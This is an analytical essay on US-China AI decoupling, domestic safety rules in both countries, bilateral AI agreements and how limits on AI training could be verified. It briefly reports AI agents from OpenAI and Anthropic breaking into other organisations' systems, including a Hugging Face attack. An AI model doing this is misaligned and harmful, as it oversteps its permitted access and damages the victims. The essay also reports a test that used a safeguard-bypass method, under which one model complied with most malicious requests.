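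China's experience is a closer comparison. In 2023 regulators held back Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the search company Baidu, for about six months while they assessed it. According to Abiri, most leading Chinese models later passed the assessment in weeks, once companies had standard paperwork. An American developer would lose most of its lead in a six-month wait, but very little in a three-week one. Abiri concedes that bad regulation can be expensive, and concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do.

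I find him most convincing on the third assumption. If an American company releases an untested model that helps people break into hospital networks, criminals can use it against American hospitals. A rival that copies or steals the model gets the same ability a few months later.

None of this is specific to decoupling, however, because Abiri blames the belief in a race, and two countries could hold that belief while trading freely. Decoupling might even strengthen safety rules if it convinced American leaders that their lead was secure enough for them to accept some regulation, which is roughly what Amodei hopes for.

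### Who is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, think some of these actors believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. They compare the technology industry to earlier lobbies that had inside information, stood to gain from confrontation and exaggerated foreign dangers.

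Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close, and that China's leaders have not made AGI a national target. The leaders want AI to raise productivity in factories, hospitals and offices. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, adds that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions it only as something to explore. Beijing also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require.

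People who think China has serious ambitions in AI point to the government's 2017 goal of leading the world in the field by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Alibaba announced in September 2026 that it would develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, several times the size of most current ones. Abiri, who doesn't want to encourage a race, thinks Chinese leaders also treat AI as a contest for national survival. He cites a 2018 speech in which President Xi told officials to take the high ground in core AI technologies.

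Low spending is also weak evidence of low ambition. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But a company that can't buy enough chips will spend less on them, however much it wants to build AGI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim holds up fairly well for the Chinese government and less well for Chinese companies. Chinese state media also publish calls for caution. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences headed "Better slow than sorry". One interview isn't enough to establish what Xi wants, and outsiders see little of how Beijing makes these decisions.

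American rules depend most on what Americans believe. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models before release. According to Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, although he gave other reasons, chiefly that the bill's requirements depended on models' size and cost instead of how people used them.

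### American rules since 2022

If separation weakens domestic rules, American rules should have become weaker as Washington cut links with China and recovered when it restored them.

| Date | Links with China | Rules in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad chip controls | No binding federal rules for frontier models |
| October 2023 | Tighter chip controls | Executive order makes developers report safety tests |
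| January 2025 | Biden issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Trump repeals the executive order a week later |
| May to August 2025 | Trump abandons the Diffusion Rule and lets H20 sales resume | House votes to block state AI laws; Senate refuses |
| September 2025 | Controls extended to affiliates of listed companies, later suspended | California passes a safety law |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 | Trump orders challenges to state laws; New York passes a safety law |
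| September 2026 | The two governments agree on a channel for AI incidents | Voluntary White House accord |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Trump rejects global rules |

Powers that governments acquire for rivalry can also support safety rules. The Biden administration tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023, and on 30 October the president signed an executive order on AI under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and share the results of their safety tests, but the order did not stop them from releasing a model that did badly on them.

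President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the repeal was right, because the order had held American companies back regardless of whether China would restrict its own. R1 can't have been the reason for the repeal, because the Republican Party had already promised it in its July 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

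Trump then loosened limits on chip sales and tried to stop states from making new AI rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Many senators cared more about protecting children, artists and the powers of their states. In December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, three days after he said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

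Two large states, California and New York, passed AI safety laws anyway. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the biggest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It is weaker than SB 1047 because it does not require tests before release. New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties from January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The same chip controls apply in every state, so decoupling can't explain why these two acted and most did not.

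On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It protects the public less than the 2023 order in that a company can withdraw, but it goes further by including outside auditors, which the order did not require.

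The accord came after a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Those break-ins are a more likely cause than chip policy, since Washington did not restrict remote access to chips until November.

Trump addressed leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the remote-access rule took effect. He called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). He also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not let anything control or stifle the technology. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he has repeatedly warned that international rules could hold America back in its race with China. A day earlier, Canada's prime minister, Mark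 Carney, had told the forum that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk".

The speech doesn't show that separation and deregulation go together. Trump had also rejected global rules while he was loosening chip sales, and the speech changed no domestic law. Within days, Bessent was describing an agreement with Xi on human involvement in military decisions. Trump seems to object more to rules made by international bodies than to limits on AI in general.

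### A change of government

The US weakened its federal AI safety rules when the government changed, not when it cut links with China. Biden restricted chip exports to China and added safety rules, while Trump at first relaxed both. If anything, this is the opposite of what we would expect if decoupling weakened safety rules.

Two administrations are too few to show that decoupling strengthens safety rules. If each had chosen its chip policy and its safety policy by separate coin tosses, the two policies would still have matched in both administrations one time in four. Coincidences are common in a record like this. For example, Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, the same day that BIS extended its controls to affiliates of listed companies, and there's no reason to think that either decision caused the other.

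Decoupling could also weaken safety rules slowly. The controls of 2022 and 2023 may have led voters and members of Congress to see AI as a contest with China, which would have made the repeal of 2025 easier to defend. The dates don't rule this out. The remote-access rule could be a better test, because the same president who signed the accord has now tightened controls. If Congress blocked state laws in 2027 and cited competition with China as the reason, the case against decoupling would be stronger, although growing fear of Chinese models could produce the same vote.

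### Chinese rules since 2022

China is useful for comparison because its leadership has stayed the same. As the split deepened, Beijing kept adding rules.

| Date | Measure | Main concern | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Rules on public generative AI services | Political and illegal content, data, users' rights | Yes |
| September 2025 | Rules on labelling AI-generated content | Deception | Yes |
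| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Many risks, including weapons and loss of control | No |
| July 2026 | Rules on human-like services | Emotional dependence and harm to users | Yes |
| October 2026 | Draft export controls on advanced AI | Foreign access to capable models | Not yet final |

These rules can limit what companies offer. ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable some custom agents before the rules on human-like services took effect, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). American lobbyists would therefore be wrong to claim that Chinese developers face no regulation.

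In one fairly clear case, Beijing softened a rule. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules would have required every provider to get a licence in advance and guarantee that its material was accurate. The final version, in July, dropped both demands but kept security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, thinks Beijing was lenient to give Chinese companies an advantage.

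The change came nine months after the first American chip controls, which is consistent with the worry that decoupling weakens safety rules. But it also came eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, during a weak economic recovery, when Beijing was trying to repair its relations with technology companies. Any of these could have been enough to cause the change. Abiri warns that scholars have to infer Beijing's reasons from public statements and successive drafts.

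China has also been slow to pass a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its plan for 2025. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it left the law out to help companies compete or because officials couldn't agree on the contents.

### Content and dangerous capability

Most of China's binding rules concern what a model tells the public rather than what it could help someone do. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings might still explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Regulators check content by asking the model questions and reading its answers. To test for dangerous capabilities, researchers try to get past the model's refusals, then see whether it can break into a network or guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

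TC260-003, the technical standard for China's 2023 rules on content checks, lists 31 kinds of risk and requires developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on one list and no more than 5 per cent of those on another, so that it can't pass by refusing everything. A question about making a bomb could appear on the first list. But a model that refuses such a question may still be able to answer it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing.

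The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could train a system capable of serious cyberattacks and run it internally without this review. Graylin's count of more than 700 checks therefore shows that Beijing is willing to delay products, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone has tested those products for dangerous abilities.

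The Safety Governance Framework comes closer because it covers weapons and loss of control, but companies don't have to follow it. American law has a similar gap, since SB 53 makes developers describe their tests for catastrophic risks but largely lets them choose the tests.

### Controls on China's most capable models

In 2026 Beijing began to consider restricting access to AI models based on their capability. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. Worry about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had added to the pressure for restrictions.

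The draft that followed in October covers 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the draft would restrict models that are trained on "important data" and that either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten best on measures such as performance, usage and safety. The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control and to stop criminals or other hostile groups from using it to attack infrastructure. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports another threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, the same number used in Biden's repealed order.

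Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the computation set by the training threshold, so that threshold would cover few Chinese models for now. The parameter threshold would matter sooner, because Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both reach it.

The ministry's safety reasons may be sincere, but the draft is poorly designed for safety alone. Restricting models that rank highly for safety would be a strange way to prevent accidents. Foreign customers, including hackers, could still use many Chinese models through websites and apps. The government would also offer open-source exports automatic licences or other simple procedures. The draft would do more to stop rivals from obtaining the most valuable Chinese technology than to make developers test it.

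The draft addresses danger partly by limiting who may use a model, as did the American order of June 2026 that denied foreign nationals access to two Anthropic models. A ban on foreign users may reduce some misuse, but it doesn't help if the model malfunctions in its developer's data centre.

The draft is a form of decoupling, so separation can produce new rules as well as weaken existing ones. Consultation on the draft ended on 15 November, and the final version could be narrower.

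### What Chinese developers test

The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against reckless AI development, asked experts to grade companies on safety for its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*. The Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek each received an F. In the December edition they rose to a D, and Alibaba, graded for the first time, received a D minus. Among the American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C plus, but xAI and Meta also got a D.

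These grades depend heavily on what companies publish. A developer that tests carefully but keeps the results private scores badly, and Chinese companies may publish less because they report to regulators instead. In December 2025, METR, an American research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies for handling severe risks, none of them Chinese. A written policy doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since the company can change it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

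Direct tests don't depend on what companies disclose. In September 2025 CAISI used a common method of getting round safeguards to test DeepSeek's R1-0528 and several American models. With this method, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American ones. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, so it isn't a neutral judge, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss. The result shows that R1-0528 had weak safeguards, though DeepSeek may still have tested for danger.

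Some Chinese laboratories test AI models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It judged that no model had crossed its most serious "red lines". It updated the work in February 2026. Commercial developers may use such tests, but no binding Chinese rule clearly requires them to do so before release.

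The American and British evaluations of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in 2026 mainly measured the models' capabilities, so they are less useful for judging how carefully the developers had checked the models. There is decent evidence that leading Chinese developers were behind Anthropic and OpenAI on safety in 2025, but little evidence about whether they have since caught up or fallen further behind.

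The difference is also hard to blame on decoupling. Meta and Anthropic operate under the same federal rules and have the same access to chips, yet their grades were far apart, so a company's own priorities evidently matter a great deal. Separation could still have deprived Chinese developers of some outside help. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the international network of government AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that the US government blacklisted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research laboratory.

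### Race rhetoric without decoupling

Companies used China as an argument against regulation before the chip controls existed. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restricting American technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. A year earlier, according to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

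The argument also persisted when Washington relaxed the controls. Sacks wanted the world, including China, to run on American chips, but he still cited competition with China to justify repealing Biden's order. The rhetoric did not always prevent regulation, since Biden also wanted to beat China and still signed the order.

Decoupling may still make the argument against slowing down more persuasive. A government that restricts trade has to explain why, and officials who have spent years calling Chinese AI a threat may find it hard to tell voters that American companies can safely slow down. Companies can then cite the same threat to oppose safety rules. This seems plausible to me, but we can't tell from events since 2022 how large the effect is.

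The distinction matters because Washington could keep its chip controls and stop describing AI as a race for dominance, or drop the controls and keep describing it that way. It came close to the second in July 2025, when it let Nvidia resume H20 sales and published an AI Action Plan whose first line says the United States is racing for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the plan came out. One Chinese participant there said the plan had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

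## Whether limits on AI can be agreed and checked between separate industries

In the autumn of 2026 American and Chinese officials negotiated about AI while their governments drew up new controls on chips and models. The two sides agreed to keep talking, to warn each other about serious AI incidents and, according to Bessent, to keep people involved in major military operations. None of this limits what a company may train or release. Such a limit would probably need inspections, which get harder as the two industries separate.

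### What the two governments have agreed

| Date | Item | Who published it | Arrangements for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | No agreement to publish | None |
| November 2024 | Human control of any decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | None |
| September 2026 | Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments | None needed |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | None so far |
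| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | Neither; Bessent described it on television | None so far |

The American and Chinese accounts of Biden's meeting with Xi in Lima both include a statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the firmest statement about weapons because it appears in both accounts. But those accounts are press releases, not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's launch procedures.

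The current talks began on 20 September 2026, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Washington kept chip controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). That avoided a repeat of the Geneva talks, where the Chinese delegation had mainly wanted to discuss lifting the controls. China's Commerce Ministry says the two countries held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

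Both governments published texts at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them side by side. The texts match on the main points, as both include a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese State Council calls it AI and promises the exchange "in November". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House claim that the two leaders had agreed on the American term, which the Chinese text doesn't use.

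The channel may not exist yet. Both texts record an agreement to establish it, but two months later The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described only an agreement in principle to explore a way for the two countries to notify each other. Its scope and operation were still unclear. Bessent wanted the talks to produce protocols for runaway AI agents and for attacks by non-state groups, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

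If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could not warn Beijing until it heard from the company, which might not know. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack (2026), the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. A hotline between the two governments would make little difference during a delay like that unless companies also had a duty to look for such incidents and report them.

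The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, again within the trade consultations, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December. Trump and Xi may discuss the subject at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend (AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)).

The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said in September that Beijing was willing to continue it, but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Trump rejects global regulation, so a bilateral channel may appeal to him partly because it isn't a step towards it.

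### The unpublished understanding on military AI

VOA notes that the military understanding Bessent described to CNBC does not appear in any written statement released after the Shenzhen meeting. In the Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, 2026). That account is compatible with what Bessent said, but it doesn't mention armed forces.

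Bessent also gave more than one version of the rule. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another version, they should be involved before either country launches a "major military operation". The difference matters for the guns on many warships that can track and shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor's approval. The first version would forbid using them that way, and the second would allow it.

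Even the narrower version leaves a lot open. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. If one approval is enough, an officer could authorise a week of bombing and let software choose a thousand targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

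The understanding could still be useful. It covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and a Chinese or American officer who opposes an autonomous system can now cite the president's reported view. But until Beijing confirms the understanding in its own words, it is better to treat it as one participant's account of a conversation.

### The chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the United States wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Less than a week later Washington announced its rule against renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

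Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November. The next day Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. In Shenzhen, Xi made no public threat of new retaliation, according to ot.gr's *Κίνα* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times analysis. So a new control, even one that threatens a large part of China's computing power, doesn't automatically stop the two governments from talking about AI or reaching an agreement.

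The timing is weak evidence that trade and restraint are independent. Officials may have settled the military understanding before the rule came out, and it requires little of either country. Beijing may also be waiting for a better time to retaliate. The same analysis suggests that it could do so selectively, for example by penalising particular American technology companies or tightening mineral licences for military customers. The timing also does not show that pressure produced the agreement, since nobody knows what Xi would have accepted without the rule.

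The AI dialogue is also tied to trade because it takes place within the trade consultations. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the officials who run the dialogue would be fighting over tariffs and rare earths.

Military talks between the United States and China show how easily a government can suspend communication. Officers from the two countries have met since 1998 to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they didn't resume until April 2024 (UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*). If talks on AI were suspended like this whenever relations soured, the two countries would be without them when they most needed them.

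Military channels between the two countries are active for now. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington, and officers met in Shanghai later that month, during the Shenzhen summit. The two militaries are also drafting a memorandum on preventing accidents, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that progress has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves.

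### Seeing enough without seeing too much

A limit on AI development would need much more verification than talks do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but a rival may also use what they see to choose where to strike or to catch up. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to satisfy one side without endangering the other.

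A simplified version of the argument fits in two lines. Suppose a country gains G if it cheats and gets away with it, loses L if the other side catches it, and gets caught with probability q. Cheating doesn't pay if qL is at least (1 − q)G, which means

q ≥ G / (G + L).

If G is 10 and L is 30, inspectors have to catch at least 25 per cent of violations. Suppose that inspections also expose secrets, and that catching a share q of violations does 15q of harm to the inspected country. If the agreement is worth 6 to that country, it will accept inspections only if 15q is no more than 6, so q can't exceed 40 per cent. Any level between 25 and 40 per cent works. If exposing secrets did twice as much harm, the ceiling would fall to 20 per cent, which is below the 25 per cent minimum, and no deal would be possible even though both countries wanted one.

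Coe and Vaynman's cases include Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons that year but kept obstructing the United Nations inspectors. Saddam Hussein had some reason to fear the inspections, which American intelligence used to eavesdrop on the forces that protected him. American and British aircraft bombed some of those forces in December 1998. The American government took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, so Iraq couldn't prove that it had mostly complied.

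AI inspectors would face the same problem, because a model's code and data can reveal commercial and military secrets. Inspectors who also saw the trained parameters could steal the model by copying them.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in their "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is used throughout the economy. Their *Dual Use Deception* (2023) suggests that either difficulty would be easier to manage alone. A uranium enrichment plant, for example, is also hard to classify from outside, because the same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. But a country needs only a few such plants, so inspectors can go inside them without inspecting the rest of the economy.

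People who want to limit AI have mostly tried to inspect hardware instead of software. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and months of work. In these respects, a large data centre resembles a uranium enrichment plant more than software does. The comparison is imperfect because one data centre may serve hospitals, banks and the army on the same day, but there are far fewer large data centres than computers running AI.

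### Counting chips

The simplest proposal is a register of advanced chips. Factories would report each chip they made, owners would report where it went, and inspectors would check a sample.

Some checks could be done remotely. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location. In the usual design, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. This is accurate enough to distinguish a chip in Texas from one in Shanghai, but it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

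Chinese regulators have treated such features as a security concern. When they summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged risks in its H20 chip, they cited American calls to build tracking into exported chips. A device that helps the United States enforce its export rules is hard to reuse as a neutral tool for checking a treaty.

A register must also start with a reliable count of existing chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Even factory records can list the wrong buyer. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (2025) reports that Huawei obtained more than two million processor dies from TSMC by ordering them through another company.

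Small errors in the count could matter a lot. Suppose China declares two million chips, each about as fast as an H100, and the true number is 5 per cent higher. The 100,000 undeclared chips, working at 40 per cent of their rated speed, would perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They would take about a month to pass 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's repealed order.

### Watching data centres

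A hidden data centre with 100,000 H100s would still use about 140 megawatts, including servers and cooling, and would need large cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Governments could therefore find most of the biggest data centres without anyone's permission. But a country could disguise the power use by putting the chips next to a large aluminium smelter, which uses even more electricity, or by spreading them over ten sites. Spreading them out would slow training, though perhaps not enough to deter a country from doing it.

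Inspectors would need to know what the chips inside a declared data centre were doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues describe six layers of checking. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, which could record traffic between them or measure the power they draw. The other three depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers.

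Each layer is meant to catch violations that the others miss. If each had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 95 per cent. But a government that controls the site and its staff might defeat several layers at once, so the real figure could be much lower. Baker and colleagues also say that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of this technology.

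*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic and concludes that countries could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology. The two assessments differ less than they seem to, because existing methods can check a lot if a government lets foreign inspectors into its data centres, and the untested technology matters most when a government refuses.

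### Checking a declared training run

Yonadav Shavit worked out how inspectors might check training itself in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. The method has four steps:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if any parameter changed, but nobody can work back from it to the parameters.
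2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the model.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and collect their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which declared run produced each fingerprint. Inspectors repeat a short stretch of that run on computers both sides trust, and check that it produces the same result.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a developer used 10,000 of a country's million chips for a secret run, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so every proposal of this kind depends on a complete register.

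A limit on the size of training runs would also go out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, and monitoring every cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so smaller clusters could do little harm today.

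If better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take about 10²² in four years, and the 16 chips could train it in under three weeks. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research into better methods. This follows from their aim, but it brings back the original difficulty, because such research is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

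### What separate chip supplies change

While both countries use chips from the same factories, foreign governments can start counting China's chips outside China. TSMC knows how many processors it makes, Nvidia knows whom it sells them to, and Washington can cut off a buyer who refuses to account for them. Chips that Chinese developers rent abroad are also fairly easy to track, since a company in Malaysia or Singapore runs the data centre and has records of its customers. The remote-access rule encourages Chinese developers to move that work home, and as they do, foreign governments will see less of it.

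Nobody outside China has a similar count of chips from Chinese factories. Beijing would have to declare its output and let inspectors verify it. The INF Treaty set a precedent by stationing American inspectors for thirteen years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, where they could X-ray large containers leaving the plant. Chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles, because a standard carrier for 25 silicon wafers is about the size of a suitcase and can hold around 1,500 large AI processors that have yet to be tested and packaged. Inspectors would probably have to follow the processors through packaging, where factories join them to their memory, and into the data centre.

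Separation also reduces what a country loses if it is caught breaking an agreement. In the earlier example, a 25 per cent chance of detection was enough to make a country keep its word, because it would lose 30 if caught. Suppose 20 of that was access to foreign chips, and the country now makes its own. Its loss, L, falls to 10, and the chance of detection has to rise to 50 per cent. But the country will accept only enough inspection to catch 40 per cent of violations, so the agreement is no longer possible.

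Better inspection tools could make an agreement possible again. If they revealed less unnecessary information, so that the loss from inspection fell from 15q to 10q, the country would accept a detection rate of up to 60 per cent. American, Russian and international experts worked on a similar problem in the 1990s, trying to confirm that a container held plutonium from a warhead without revealing the warhead's design. They developed instruments that take a secret measurement and show only yes or no. Each side worries that the other has tampered with such a device. One answer is to build several identical copies and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

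Separating the industries favours monitoring devices outside the chip. Chinese officials are unlikely to trust a security feature that Nvidia designed, and Americans are unlikely to trust one from Huawei. But engineers from both countries could build and examine a separate device that works with either company's hardware.

Separation might make Beijing more willing to accept inspections in one respect. With a shared supply, Washington can count China's chips and cut them off, while Beijing can do neither to American companies. To China, an agreement that relied on that supply would look like consenting to American export controls. If each country made its own chips, both would have to open their factories and data centres to each other on similar terms. Chinese leaders might prefer that, but Congress would probably find it hard to accept American companies having to admit inspectors acting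 for China.

A chip register may be easiest to start now. If Huawei makes about 600,000 of its leading chips in 2026, an inspector could still hope to account for nearly all of them. After several years of rapid growth, a 5 per cent error would leave many more chips unaccounted for.

### Three limits compared

A limit needs more checking when it is more tempting to break. The table applies the same formula to three kinds of agreement, using invented gains from cheating. It shows the chance of detection each agreement would need if a country caught cheating lost 30, and if separation reduced that loss to 10.

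| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Detection needed, loss of 30 | Detection needed, loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | 1 | 3% | 9% |
| Human approval of major operations | 10 | 25% | 50% |
| Cap on training runs | 100 | 77% | 91% |

A hotline for reporting AI accidents between the two governments would hardly need inspectors. One government might keep quiet about an embarrassing accident, but the other would lose little by having the hotline and would find out about many serious incidents on its own. Separating the industries barely affects this, though companies with no partners in the other country may be slower to notice a shared problem.

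Countries would be tempted to break a rule requiring human approval of attacks mainly during a war, when a few seconds might decide a battle. Compliance is also almost impossible to check beforehand, because a drone that needs an officer's permission to attack looks the same as one that doesn't, and an engineer could change one into the other with a software update. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann (2013) suggested that each country keep sealed records of its attacks and give the other side a digital fingerprint of each record at the time. If a country were later accused of letting a machine decide, it could open the record and use the fingerprint to show that nobody had altered it. This could help settle a dispute after an accident, but it wouldn't stop a country that had decided to cheat or had staged the approval.

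The nuclear version of the rule needs little checking, because neither government is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war. Governments would gain more from breaking the rule as it extends further into ordinary combat.

A cap on training needs by far the most checking. A country that thought the winner would take everything might gain enormously from one secret run, so even a one-in-four chance of escaping detection could tempt it. Inspectors would need to find nearly every large stock of chips and know what the chips were being used for, which would be hard even if the two countries still traded freely. In this example, separation makes the biggest difference to the military rule, doubling the chance of detection that the rule needs, although more trade would not make a drone's software easier to see.

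Gilad Abiri argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) that the US-China AI dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would be something between a hotline and a cap. Governments could check the results of such a rule fairly easily when a model is public. American testers can already download a Chinese open-weight model and see whether it helps with a cyberattack. This wouldn't prove that the developer had tested the model before release, but if the model was dangerous, Washington would have a good reason to ask whether the developer had.

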